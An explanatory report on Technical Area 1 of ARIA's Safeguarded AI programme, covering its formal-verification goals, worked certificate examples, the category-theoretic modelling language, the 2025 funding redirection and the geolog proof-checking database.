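# Technical Area 1 of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme: theory, software, interfaces and sociotechnical work

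## What is Technical Area 1 for, and how has its purpose changed?

Technical Area 1 (TA1) is the part of the Safeguarded AI programme that builds shared tools for describing systems mathematically and checking proofs about their safety. The programme belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a research funder that the British Parliament set up by statute and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology oversees. Safeguarded AI has a budget of £59m and runs from 2024 to late 2027. Each ARIA programme has a single Programme Director, who sets out its aims in a programme thesis, picks the people and teams to fund (called Creators) and may redirect the work midway. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by "davidad", launched Safeguarded AI, and Nora Ammann now directs it.

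The central technique has always been formal verification, which means giving a mathematical proof, checkable by computer, that a system meets a stated requirement. ARIA's intended use for it has changed. The first plan aimed at AI systems that would run things like power grids and supply chains under proven limits on harm, and beyond that at an international consensus to run powerful AI only in this way. In November 2025 ARIA announced that it had cancelled the programme's machine-learning area and would enlarge TA1. The tools are now intended mainly for large fleets of AI agents that write software, hardware designs and scientific models together with proofs about them.

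### The original plan

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) argued that the usual tests of AI can reveal problems, but that passing them gives little assurance about the prompts nobody tried. An evaluation gives a model a finite set of prompts and counts the unsafe answers. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst answers they can. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covers an infinite family of starting conditions and quantifies the remaining risk.

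To obtain such a guarantee, people and AI systems would first write a world model, a formal description of the relevant part of reality and how it can change, including what is uncertain about it. They would add a specification, a formal statement of which behaviours are acceptable. AI would then propose a controller and search for a certificate, a mathematical object that shows the controller meets the specification and is easier to check than to find. A proof checker, a small trusted program, would accept the certificate only if every step was valid. Dalrymple used the term "gatekeeper" for the AI system that carries out this procedure and lets another AI act only where it has established safety.

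A rainwater tank is enough to show all of these at work. Suppose the tank overflows at 10 metres and the level moves up or down by one metre each hour. With the drain valve open, the level rises with some probability *p* and otherwise falls. Nobody knows *p* exactly, only that it is at most 1/11 even in heavy rain. The probability distributions that fit this description form a credal set, a convex set of distributions that stands in for the single right one when nobody knows it. With the valve closed, the level may do anything, including rise every hour. That is the world model. The specification: starting from 5 metres or lower, the probability of an overflow within 24 hours must be at most 1 in 400, whichever distribution in the set is the true one. The controller is a one-line rule that opens the valve at 6 metres and above and closes it below that. (In the programme it would more often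 contain a neural network.)

The certificate can be a score for each water level. The score is 1 at 10 metres, falls tenfold with each metre the water drops until it reaches 0.00001 at 5 metres, and stays at 0.00001 below that. Checking the certificate takes three observations.

- Between 6 and 9 metres the valve is open. If the current score is *V*, the average score an hour later is at most (1/11) × 10*V* + (10/11) × *V*/10, which equals *V*. So the score does not rise on average.
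- At 5 metres the valve is closed, and the worst case is a certain rise to 6 metres, which adds 0.00009.
- Below 5 metres an hour's change leaves the score where it was.

Over 24 hours, then, the average score can rise to at most 0.00001 + 24 × 0.00009 = 0.00217. The score is never negative and equals 1 at an overflow, so the probability of an overflow cannot exceed that average. Since 0.00217 is less than 1/400, the controller passes. Anyone can check this by hand, but finding a suitable score is harder, and for an electricity grid it is very hard. Because a score is so much easier to check than to find, Dalrymple was willing to leave the search to powerful AI systems, which nobody would need to trust.

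The proof holds only for the tank in the model. If a real storm can raise the level by two metres in an hour and the model rules that out, the proof doesn't show that the real tank is safe. Dalrymple therefore insisted that teams of people audit the world models, in a language they can read, and wanted software to compare incoming data with the model while the system ran. The models also have to be compositional, meaning that facts about the whole follow from facts about the parts and how they connect. The tank's pump, for instance, draws power from the grid, and in Dalrymple's example a lockdown in an epidemic model changes the demand in a model of the power supply. For AI controllers, Dalrymple suggested a subtler specification that limits the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been safe had it done nothing.

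The plan had three technical areas, each intended to answer a different kind of sceptic. TA1, then called "Scaffolding", was intended to answer people who think nobody can formally define safety in the real world. The machine-learning area had to show that AI systems can satisfy such a definition and still outperform existing ones. The applications area had to get an organisation to put such a system into production.

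### The four parts and their calls for proposals

TA1 has four parts, which the tank example can illustrate. TA1.1, Theory, has to supply a mathematical language for describing the tank, the credal set, the specification and the score. TA1.2 turns that language into software that stores these descriptions, runs the checks and tracks changes to the tank. TA1.3 is about how people and AI can write and review this material together, so that a water engineer with no training in logic can notice that the assumption about storms is wrong. TA1.4 deals with two questions that no proof can settle: who decides that 1 in 400 is acceptable, and what say the people living downhill should have.

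The theory, TA1.1, comes first. In the first call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), ARIA said it was starting there because most of the programme's thesis depended on whether that work made progress. TA1.2 depends directly on TA1.1, and the software teams' first task in the joint call for TA1.2 and TA1.3, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), was to write a requirements document with the theorists. The interface designers in turn need TA1.2's software to build on and its users to tell them what is missing.

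TA1.4 was a late addition to Technical Area 1. Dalrymple had first placed it in the machine-learning area, but moved it because he thought any successful application would need it and that several academic groups working in the open would suit it better than one closed institution. Its processes for agreeing on risk would feed into the tools through TA1.3's interfaces. In the TA1.4 call, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (2024), ARIA suggested that the social scientists could also tell the tool builders which features collective deliberation requires.

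| Part | Call opened | Budget | Awards expected | Projects listed or funded | Length | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA1.1 Theory | 11 April 2024 | up to £3.5m for the first year | 10–16 | 22 | to September 2025 | £1.9m (estimate), to September 2026 |
| TA1.4 Sociotechnical integration | 15 October 2024 | £3.4m | 2–6 teams | 6 | up to 18 months | £1m, separate call expected around late 2026 |
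| TA1.2 Backend and TA1.3 Human-computer interface | 11 February 2025 | £14.2m together | 3–6 teams | 8 | 27 months (TA1.2), 30 months (TA1.3) | none; decision after 12 months on whether each team continues |

These sums total £24m of the £59m, and more than half of the £24m is for software and interfaces. ARIA also spread the money more widely than it had expected. The programme's older web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, lists six more theory projects than the planned maximum.

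All of this work has to be open. Under the calls for TA1.1, TA1.2 and TA1.3, Creators must release software under both the MIT and Apache 2 licences, so that users can choose either, and publish everything else under a Creative Commons licence that lets others reuse it with credit. Anyone who takes out a patent must pledge not to use it aggressively against others. For TA1.4, ARIA asked for open-access publication and open-source software.

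The main reason was to speed up adoption and the circulation of ideas. A second reason came from the gatekeeper plan. Dalrymple imagined TA1 as the platform for a global assurance mechanism, in which rival countries or companies check certificates from each other's AI systems to confirm that the systems comply with international norms. Private rights split among many owners would hinder this, as would a checker whose code the other side could not inspect. For the machine-learning area, by contrast, Dalrymple wanted strict confidentiality and tight control of model weights, because a method for making AI obey any specification would also help people who write harmful ones.

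### The 2025 redirection

ARIA planned to fund one organisation to do that machine-learning work, through a single £18m grant with applications due by 1 October 2025. The organisation would adapt frontier models so that they could write world models, search for proofs and train verifiable controllers.

ARIA never made the £18m award. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview of 28 November 2025, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI capabilities, had also exceeded expectations for four or five models in a row. He therefore expected many of the skills the money was meant to buy to "come online soon by default", which made a dedicated team worth much less than when the programme began. He told colleagues that he would more likely than not select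 no one. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they should not stop immediately, and the chief executive agreed. Dalrymple based his reasoning on this forecast about general-purpose models and did not criticise the applicants.

The same forecast explains why the money went to TA1. If ordinary frontier models will soon be good at writing proofs, paying for a specialised prover makes little sense, but those models still need a language to write proofs in and a checker to verify them. In the ARIA interview, Dalrymple also expected the toolkit and AI models to benefit each other. AI companies could train their models on the open-source toolkit, and a proof checker gives feedback that is harder to game than a set of tests, because a proof must cover every case, while a program can pass tests by handling only the cases tested. Models with that training would then make the toolkit more useful.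 In *Safeguarded AI*, the new thesis of May 2026, Ammann confirms that the £18m moved to TA1 to widen its ambition and speed up delivery.

The second change Ammann names is political. The first thesis included a theory of how countries and companies might come to cooperate. Dalrymple treated the decision as a game in which each player chooses whether to commit to a long period of using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. The outcome depends on how many years the safe route takes and what share of unconstrained AI's profits it yields along the way. Dalrymple estimated that people at the time expected 30 years and 3 per cent, which would leave no player wanting to cooperate. A successful programme was supposed to shift those expectations to 13 years and 6 per cent, turning the game into a stag hunt, in which it is rational for each player to cooperate as long as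 the others do.

By May 2026 Ammann judged a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely, and turned the programme towards societal resilience instead. The thesis gives no separate reason for that judgement. ARIA comes closest to giving one in an update on the programme's current page, *Safeguarded AI*, which states that progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI, meaning AI that serves attackers as well as legitimate users, might not become openly available. ARIA does not spell out the connection, but a pact among a few developers to keep their models behind gatekeepers protects much less once anyone can download a comparable model. Faster progress also makes a 13-year wait look worse to every player in Dalrymple's game.

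TA1, which ARIA renamed "Tooling", now has a broader purpose. The first plan was to verify AI controllers acting in the physical world, while the second covers whatever AI agents produce, including code, cryptography, chip designs, scientific models and control systems. Ammann argues that agents already write software far faster than people can check it, and that a small human team should be able to steer and audit a much larger fleet of agents if each piece of work comes with a proof. This approach still depends partly on the agents, and Ammann lists as an open question how far AI can speed up formal methods if models turn out less reliable or less well aligned than they are now. The licence rule also remains, but Ammann now defends it on the grounds of reuse, scrutiny and building a community around the toolkit, and no longer mentions mutual inspection between rivals.

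The old applications area became the new Technical Area 2 and now focuses on cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22m on eight projects there that test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure. Teams on such projects work in eight-week sprints while a separate red team attacks what they build, according to ARIA's funding page, *Safeguarded AI*.

ARIA has not published how it divided the £18m within TA1. Ammann's thesis gives only the total, and ARIA's quarterly spending lists label awards by programme, not by technical area. For example, ARIA (2026) lists a grant of £186,017 to Timaeus Research in February 2026 under "Safeguarded AI Programme". The published figures for TA1's original £24m, the extra £18m and the £22m for cybersecurity add up to £64m, which is £5m more than the programme's whole budget, even without the early work in the other two areas.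 Some of the TA1 figures were ceilings or estimates, so actual spending there may be lower, or part of the £18m may have gone elsewhere.

Ammann, who had helped run the programme as its Technical Specialist since before its launch, took over as director in early 2026. ARIA's announcement is undated, but ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), an article published on 30 April, describes the handover as recent. Dalrymple stayed on as Technical Advisor. ARIA assured the TA1 Creators at the time that their contracts, funding and objectives would not change, so the theorists kept the task ARIA had set them in 2024.

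## What mathematical language is TA1.1 trying to define?

The theorists have to define a language that can express world models, specifications, controllers and certificates. The definition has to cover syntax (the rules for building expressions and storing them as data) and semantics (what each expression stands for mathematically).

Existing modelling languages each suit one kind of system. Differential equations describe quantities that change smoothly, like the voltage on a transmission line. Markov processes describe systems that jump at random between states. Petri nets describe tokens that move between places, like parcels passing through depots. A power grid or a supply chain has parts of all these kinds, and a neural network may control some of them. Ammann argues in ARIA's May 2026 thesis that choosing any single language would limit the toolkit's uses from the start. Using several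 side by side doesn't solve the problem either if the aim is a proof about the whole system, because each has its own notions of state, time and error.

In its 2024 call, ARIA also described modelling researchers as split into groups unfamiliar with each other's abstractions. It planned to survey its Creators twice a year, partly to find out whether they were using each other's results.

### What ARIA asked for in 2024

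ARIA listed many requirements for the language, but only some were firm. It wrote that the language "should" combine several kinds of uncertainty, let people join models together and support version control, and it used "could" for most of the rest.

The models on the list include Petri nets, differential equations, games with many players, hybrid systems (in which smooth change alternates with sudden switches) and probabilistic programs, among which ARIA counted large language models. ARIA cared more about short descriptions than fast computation. By 2026 Ammann had described the goal more abstractly, allowing a state space to be continuous or even infinite-dimensional as long as it is σ-compact, meaning that countably many compact pieces cover it.

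A model must be able to combine probability, where the odds are known, with nondeterminism, where the possible outcomes are known but their odds are not. It must also allow for partiality, where a process may return no result. ARIA suggested credal sets, which are sets of probabilistic models, as a baseline for the first two, with the limit on harm holding for every model in the set.

ARIA wanted three ways of joining models, even models of different kinds:

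- as alternative modes with possible switches between them, like the rainwater tank with its valve open or closed
- side by side, with an interface on which they must agree, like a pump and the grid that powers it
- from output to input, so that one system's behaviour sets another's parameters, as a rainfall model might set the chance that the tank rises.

The language could also express how two models of the same thing are related. One may simulate the other exactly, simplify it without leaving out any possible behaviour, or approximate it to within a known distance.

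Specifications would combine linear inequalities between the probabilities of events at different times, such as "an overflow by midnight is at most twice as likely as an overflow by noon". ARIA wanted at least two types of certificate, with room to add more. Its candidates included the proof records that automated logic solvers produce, proofs by induction, and neural networks that serve the same function as the tank's score.

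The language had to handle a neural network of 10^8 parameters efficiently while keeping its internal structure open to reasoning. A network of that size is tiny compared with a frontier language model but large for a controller. Many networks compute a piecewise-affine function, whose graph is flat on each of a great many regions. A checker that knows the regions can bound the output on each, while one that treats the network as a black box can only sample it.

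Finally, a small change to one component should require only a small change to the description of the whole system and to its proof. Otherwise, every new pump or revised flood forecast would require starting the verification again.

### The bet on category theory

Category theory studies objects, the maps between them and how these maps combine, while ignoring what the objects are made of. Ammann is betting on it because Petri nets, electronic circuits, program syntax and many other descriptions are all diagrams in the categorical sense, collections of objects related under specific rules, so one framework can hold all of them. In *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, the mathematician John Baez (2025) gave a more practical reason, that software built on general abstract mathematics is more flexible and easier to verify. Matteo Capucci, one of the funded theorists, replied under Baez's post that much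 of the work combines things that already exist, and that the novelty is mostly in doing all of it at once.

*Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) sets out the main candidate for the framework. The theory uses double categories, which have two kinds of map where an ordinary category has one. The objects are interfaces, the ports through which a system interacts with the rest of the world. Maps of one kind are wiring patterns that join systems into a larger one. Maps of the other kind compare interfaces, and with them come maps between systems, for example from a detailed model to a simplified one. The two kinds are compatible, so simplifying each part and then wiring the results together gives a simplification of the whole system. Libkind and Myers worked this out for Petri nets and for Moore machines, which take an input, update a hidden state and produce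 an output. They also gave general constructions for systems that share variables and for systems that pass outputs to inputs.

Both the 2024 call and the 2026 thesis compare TA1.1's ambition to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970. Before Codd, a program that used a database generally had to follow the paths by which its records were stored. Codd described data as tables and queries as operations on tables, so that storage could change without changing the programs. The query language SQL grew out of this work. ARIA hopes for a similar foundation for uncertain knowledge, with AI agents as its heaviest users. TA1.1's task is much harder than Codd's because it has to accommodate a dozen kinds of model with different mathematics, whereas Codd needed one kind of object and a handful of operations. Even a framework that can represent all these models would not provide a way to prove things about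 them, so certificates need separate research.

### A worked certificate

An example invented for this report is a tank with no valve, whose level moves up one step with probability *p* and otherwise down one. The process stops if the tank is empty (level 0), and level 10 is unsafe. If the level starts at 3, how likely is it ever to reach 10?

Suppose first that *p* = 1/3, and give each level *x* the score V(*x*) = 2^(*x*−10). A step up doubles the score and a step down halves it, so the average score after one step is (1/3) × 2V + (2/3) × V/2 = V. Because the score does not rise on average, it is a supermartingale. By the same argument as for the tank with the valve, the probability of ever reaching level 10 is at most V(3) = 2^−7, or about 0.0078. The exact probability is 7/1023, or about 0.0068, so the certificate's bound is only slightly too high.

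Now suppose *p* is unknown. The average after one step is V × (1 + 3*p*)/2, which is no more than V whenever *p* is at most 1/3. The same certificate therefore covers the credal set of all probabilities up to 1/3, even if *p* varies from one step to the next.

At *p* = 0.4 it fails, because the average score rises by 10 per cent with each step. Replacing the 2 with 1.5 fixes this, because 0.4 × 1.5V + 0.6 × V/1.5 is again V. The new bound is 1.5^−7, about 0.059. The rest of the argument still holds, so re-proving the system after the change means finding one new number and checking one line of arithmetic.

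| Largest *p* allowed | Certificate | Proven bound from level 3 | Exact worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2^(*x*−10) | 0.0078 | 0.0068 |
| 0.4 | 1.5^(*x*−10) | 0.059 | 0.042 |
| 1/2 | *x*/10 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

### Is a proof about a model worth anything?

If the engineers believe that *p* is at most 1/3 but it is really 0.4, the true risk is more than five times the bound they proved. Nathan Labenz raised this dependence on the model with Dalrymple in *Alignment with Awakening*, a mid-2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. He had never seen how anyone could become confident enough in a world model to rely on it, and suspected that the method just moves the uncertainty from the AI to the model.

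The programme's 2024 requirements partly address this problem by requiring verification against a class of models wide enough to include the truth. But widening the class weakens the guarantee. In the table, allowing *p* to be as high as 1/2 leaves a bound of 0.3, which few people would accept for a flood. A wider range for *p* also doesn't help if the model omits a mechanism, such as a blocked drain.

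Dalrymple answered The Cognitive Revolution by arguing that good scientific theories are short and that physics has tested its theories at scales far beyond anything that affects infrastructure. A superhuman AI might produce a proof too complicated for anyone to follow, he said, but the proof would rest on scientific assumptions that many thousands of experts, with help from AI, could audit. He added that such a model only has to support proofs of claims like "the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1 per cent", and need not predict the weather in 15 years' time.

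This is persuasive for pipes and transformers, but much less so where the outcome depends on what people do. In her thesis, Ammann makes the related concession that verification may have to target consistency instead of correctness for climate, epidemics and the economy, where causes are uncertain.

The run-time monitoring that Dalrymple wanted, which is retained in Ammann's thesis, is a useful second defence, but it can be slow. In the tank example, a monitor would need about 200 moves to distinguish 0.4 from 1/3 with reasonable confidence. A run that starts at level 3 lasts only about 13 moves on average, so the monitor would have to pool data from about 15 runs.

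### The 22 projects

ARIA's descriptions of the theory projects fall into five broad approaches. The table also gives the status of each project on ARIA's programme page.

| Approach | Marked active | Marked closed |
|---|---|---|
| Joining systems, and the category theory behind it | David Jaz Myers (Topos Research UK); Matteo Capucci (independent); David Corfield (independent); Amar Hadzihasanovic (Tallinn University of Technology); Nicola Gambino (Manchester) | Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs (Glasgow Lab for AI Verification) |
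| Representing probability and uncertainty | Sam Staton (Oxford); Pawel Sobocinski (Tallinn University of Technology); Radu Calinescu (York) | Ohad Kammar (Edinburgh); Fabio Zanasi (University College London); Vanessa Kosoy (Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience) |
| Simplifying and comparing models | Fernando Rosas (Sussex); Filippo Bonchi (Pisa) | none |
| Logics and type systems | Ekaterina Komendantskaya (Southampton and Heriot-Watt) and Robert Atkey (Strathclyde); Alex Kavvos (Bristol); Vineet Rajani and Dominic Orchard (Kent) | Nobuko Yoshida (Oxford); Alexandra Silva (University College London and Cornell) |
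| Certificates and neural networks | Alessandro Abate (Oxford); Mirco Giacobbe (Birmingham) | Stefano Gogioso (Hashberg) |

Several projects match particular requirements closely. Hadzihasanovic works on Petri nets that switch between modes, and Staton on bounds for imprecisely known probabilities and on the theory of version control. Gogioso planned to analyse neural networks with algorithms from quantum simulation. Rajani and Orchard want a programming language whose type checker rejects a machine-learning program if its resource use could exceed a stated limit. The grants varied widely in size. The University of Oxford's *ARIA-funded research projects set to facilitate advancements in AI* lists £682,000 for Staton, £234,000 for Abate and £85,000 for Yoshida.

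### Combining certificates

Ten tanks with 11 possible levels each have about 26 billion possible combined states, but checking the tanks one at a time involves only 110 states. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) shows when such separate checks together prove something about the whole system.

The starting point is assume-guarantee reasoning, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli formulated in the 1980s. Each component has an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. An engineer checks that, from any safe state, every input that meets the assumption leads to another safe state, and that the output in a safe state always meets the guarantee. The engineer then checks the connections between components. The components' guarantees, together with the assumption about inputs from outside, must imply every component's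 assumption, and the components' guarantees must imply the guarantee for the whole system.

Capucci and Myers noticed that a component with a certificate has almost the same mathematical form as one without. The certified component is a machine built from sets in which some elements are marked as acceptable, instead of from plain sets. The double operadic rules for wiring machines together therefore also combine their certificates. A companion rule carries a certificate from a simplified model back to the detailed one.

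For differential equations the certificate is a Lyapunov function, a number attached to each state that behaves like stored energy. It is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and it falls over time unless inputs push it up. Imagine two components in a row with energies V₁ and V₂. An outside disturbance *a* drives the first, so V₁ grows at a rate of at most *a* − V₁. The first drives the second, so V₂ grows at a rate of at most *k*V₁ − V₂. Adding the two gives

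growth of (V₁ + V₂) ≤ *a* − (1 − *k*)V₁ − V₂.

If *k* is below 1, the total energy falls once the disturbance stops, and V₁ + V₂ is a certificate for the pair. The connection uses up a share *k* of the first component's damping. Capucci and Myers call this share the slack, and their rule requires some damping to be left over. If *k* is 1 or more, V₁ + V₂ is not a certificate, but *c*V₁ + V₂ is for any *c* larger than *k*. So valid certificates for the parts may need rescaling before they can be combined, and a person or an AI has to find the scale.

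The paper contains no software and leaves practical implementations to future work. Its general theorem also didn't cover the Lyapunov case, which needed a separate construction. This suggests that a single framework may not handle every case automatically.

### Certificates for temporal logic

The tank's certificate can show only that something bad is unlikely ever to happen. Many requirements are of a different kind, such as that every alarm eventually gets a response or that a pump keeps returning to idle. Engineers write these requirements in temporal logic. They belong to a wider class of conditions on infinite runs, called ω-regular, for which Giacobbe's project aims to supply certificates.

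*Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) presented a first version of the certificate two months before ARIA chose its Creators, but it could prove only that a requirement holds with probability 1. Their *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) gives upper and lower bounds on that probability. Its prototype searches for a controller and its certificate together, both polynomial, and found bounds for several infinite-state examples that existing tools could not handle. A month later, a team outside TA1.1 published a different certificate for the same class of requirements in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025). Each team described its certificate as the first, so this advance probably did not depend on ARIA's money.

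*Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) tested a related idea on computer hardware. The method translates the opposite of the requirement into an automaton that monitors the circuit. If a run breaks the requirement, the automaton can pass through certain marked states for ever. The researchers train a neural network on random runs to give every state a rank that never rises and drops each time the automaton leaves a marked state. A rank cannot drop for ever, so a valid ranking rules out any violation. Because training covers only the sampled runs, a logic solver then checks the ranking for every possible step of the circuit.

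On 194 standard problems, for any time limit under five hours, the method completed on average 60 per cent more tasks than the academic checker ABC, 34 per cent more than nuXmv and 11 per cent more than the leading commercial tool. These are strong results for using a neural network to search for a proof and a solver to check it. However, the circuits involve no probabilities, and the network serves as the certificate, so the results do not show whether the method could verify a system that contains a large network.

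### How the theory effort narrowed

ARIA planned an exploratory phase, followed by one in which a single Creator would be lead author of a "dissertation-length" document setting out the definition. It never intended 22 teams to write it together. Myers became responsible for integrating the various formalisms. Sophie Libkind leads TA1.1 jointly with him, according to her profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme.

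Baez reported a much sharper narrowing in *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)*, which he posted on Azimuth on 20 November 2025, during a programme meeting in Edinburgh. By his account, Dalrymple had recently cut off all but a few teams from the main project and left them free to do whatever they wanted. Three strands continued: a "categorical core", which is software for programming with the concepts of category theory; the double operadic theory; and example applications, including coloured Petri nets, whose tokens carry data. Baez is not part of the programme but had talked to several people who are, and he apologised for any errors.

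ARIA's project list doesn't settle the matter. In November 2025 ARIA marked 15 theory projects as active and seven as closed. Those statuses were unchanged in August 2026, although ARIA had rewritten other parts of the page, so they may be out of date. The two accounts can both be true, since a team may keep its grant while working outside the main effort. ARIA marks Jade Master's project as closed, but Baez says Master is building the Petri net example, perhaps under another contract. Some Petri net work has appeared in the programme's online notebook, where Ink & Switch's *SDCPNs* applies coloured Petri nets to an industrial gas supply chain, a truck fleet and a semiconductor factory.

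Baez wrote that Myers, Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others were to produce a 300-page "thesis" by September 2026. In May Ammann still listed the reference definition as an aim, now along with a library of results about composition. Dalrymple also gave September as the publication date in the podcast interview. As of early December 2026 there is no sign that the authors have published it, though a release this autumn could still be hard to find. In the summer, *Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations* (2026), which Myers co-wrote, still cited Libkind and Myers's 2025 paper for the theory. So did *Hyperdoctrines in DOTS*, a seminar by Nachmany (2026) on adding logic to the theory.

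## What software and interfaces are TA1.2 and TA1.3 building?

The TA1.2 teams are building a backend, and the TA1.3 teams are building interfaces for people and AI. ARIA scheduled both to start in June 2025, fifteen months before the theorists' definition of the language was due. Some of the tools already run in a web browser. The most ambitious, a database called geolog that would check proofs as it stores them, was still mostly a design in spring 2026.

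### How the backend's job changed

In the 2025 call, ARIA compared the backend to the software behind AI coding editors such as Cursor, where a person edits a document with an assistant's help. By May 2026, ARIA expected the backend's main users to be fleets of AI agents. It argued that existing proof tools are suited to people but not to large numbers of AIs working in parallel on proofs that may be several orders of magnitude larger than any so far.

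| | February 2025 call | May 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Distributed version control for models and specifications | Version control for programs and proofs too, all as structured objects and not as text |
| Checking | Type checking, and proof checking in six named formats | Proof checking inside the database, which can refuse a change that comes without a proof |
| Speed | Category-theoretic operations on GPUs | Parallel checking close to the language model, repeated only for the parts a change affects |
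| Collaboration | People and AI assistants editing together | A local copy for each agent, with synchronisation afterwards |
| Failed attempts | Counterexamples or helpful error messages | A record of counterexamples and dead ends for the next search |
| Access | Encryption and a flexible permissions system | Not on the list |

The proof formats in the 2025 call suit different problems. Alethe records the steps a logic solver took to reach its answer. A certificate of positivity shows that a polynomial never falls below zero, often by rewriting it as a sum of squares. For example, *x*² − 2*x* + 2 equals (*x* − 1)² + 1, so it is always positive. Branch-and-bound certificates divide the possible inputs into regions and give a bound for each. ARIA also wanted a connection to Lean, a proof language popular with mathematicians.

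Research on string diagrams makes the GPU requirement more practical. Category theorists use these diagrams, which are boxes joined by wires, to represent processes. Researchers have found ways to store them as arrays of integers, so that with enough processors the time to work on them grows only logarithmically with their size.

The most important change in 2026 is the new rule for writing to the database. An ordinary database rejects an entry that breaks a constraint, such as an order from a customer who does not exist. ARIA wants the database to check proofs in the same way. An agent could add the claim "this valve never opens while the pump is off" only with a valid proof, and every other agent could then rely on the claim without checking it again. The claim would be as trustworthy as the proof checker and its axioms.

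Local copies let an agent try thousands of proof steps without waiting for a distant server after each one. But the copies diverge, and someone has to merge them. Ordinary version control reports that two people edited the same line of text, whereas ARIA wants the backend to report which rule the merged version would break.

### Do proof tools really need a redesign?

In November 2026 Lean, which people designed for human use, handled an enormous AI-written proof without anyone first having to build a new kind of database. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that he had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The next day, after several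 independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

A shorter version of the proof, which appeared five days after the release, further weakens ARIA's argument about size. It has 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Michael Rubinstein's computer checks, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), confirmed both versions. If AI systems can shorten their proofs this much, infrastructure for very large proofs may be less necessary than ARIA expected.

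The Riemann hypothesis is unusually convenient to verify because its statement is short, long agreed on by mathematicians, and fixed. A model of a power grid, by contrast, changes whenever an engineer replaces a transformer, and many agents may need to edit it at once. Certifying a famous theorem in a day is very fast, but an agent checking whether its next step is valid needs an answer much sooner. Lean projects also usually keep proofs in text files under Git, a version control system that compares lines of text rather than their meaning.

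So a tool made for people can check very large AI-written proofs, and proof size alone is a weak reason to replace it. A narrower argument for new tools is that agents sharing a changing model need faster feedback and better merging. This is hard to judge because ARIA gives no measurements of how much time agents lose to existing tools. ARIA also wants to reuse existing technologies, including the small trusted checkers inside proof assistants.

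### Geolog and the chase

Geolog is both a language for writing rules and a database for storing facts that obey them. Several of the programme's teams work on it. *An introduction to the geolog project* (Lynch, 2026) describes some of the project's theses as controversial.

Its rules are written in geometric logic. Each has the form "whenever these facts hold, at least one of those holds", and the conclusion may assert that something exists. The conditions and conclusions may not contain "not" or "for every". This restriction lets an algorithm called the chase apply the rules mechanically, adding whatever the rules require until every rule is satisfied.

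Suppose, for illustration, that a plant has three rules:

1. Every valve has a controller.
2. If two controllers control the same valve, they are the same controller.
3. Every controller is manual or automatic.

Someone enters two valves, v1 and v2, and two controllers, c1 and c2, which both control v1. The chase merges c1 and c2 into one controller by rule 2, then creates a new controller, c3, for v2 by rule 1. Rule 3 then applies to both remaining controllers. It doesn't determine whether either is manual or automatic, so the chase branches into four cases: both manual, both automatic, and two with one of each. A fact that holds in all four cases follows from the data. With 20 undecided controllers there would be more than a million cases, so a practical system has to avoid listing them all.

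In *Datomic as a Backend for Geolog* (2026), the software company Obsidian Systems considered using Datomic, an existing database that keeps a full history of its facts. The company concluded that Datomic could store geolog's data, but geolog would still need its own engine to invent, merge and branch.

The chase can also run for ever. For example, if every controller must have a backup controller, each backup needs its own backup. Adding a rule that each backup's backup is the original controller stops this, because the chase can then merge the third controller with the first.

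Inventing a controller is useful for reasoning but could be dangerous in a safety check, because an engineer needs to know if a real valve has no controller. At a design meeting in April 2026, the developers planned to let users mark each rule as one the chase applies or one the database only checks afterwards (meeting notes, Obsidian Systems, 2026). If rule 1 were a check, geolog would report an error for v2.

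Merging copies of the database causes a different problem. Suppose there is a fourth rule, that no controller is both manual and automatic, and two agents work on separate copies. One records a manual controller for v2, and the other records an automatic one. Each copy is valid, but when they are combined, rule 2 makes the two controllers the same controller, which breaks the new rule. The database could keep either entry, but the rules don't determine which. The developers noted that such a merge could in general take as much work as redoing one branch, though independent proofs should usually combine easily.

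### Storing proofs as facts

Geolog's developers discussed a small example of how Geolog could hold proofs. A program computes (*a* + *b*) × *c*, and an agent tries to prove that the result is non-negative if all three inputs are. The first step shows that *a* + *b* is non-negative because *a* and *b* are. The second shows that the product is non-negative because *a* + *b* and *c* are. Each step becomes an entry in the database that refers to an inference rule and to the entries it depends on.

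Geolog can check these entries one at a time, except that it must look at the whole proof to confirm that no step depends on itself through a chain of others. An agent could therefore submit one step and learn at once which rule it had broken. The developers also wanted to let agents save incomplete proofs with a prominent warning.

Dalrymple favoured representing other logics as data inside geolog, because the database could then accept any kind of proof, including certificates imported from logic solvers. Owen Lynch worried that this would be as laborious as working with pen and paper, and preferred to extend geolog's own logic, for instance to handle real numbers. The disagreement matters for the whole programme because geolog works best with discrete structures such as valves and connections, while the certificates from TA1.1 contain many probabilities and inequalities.

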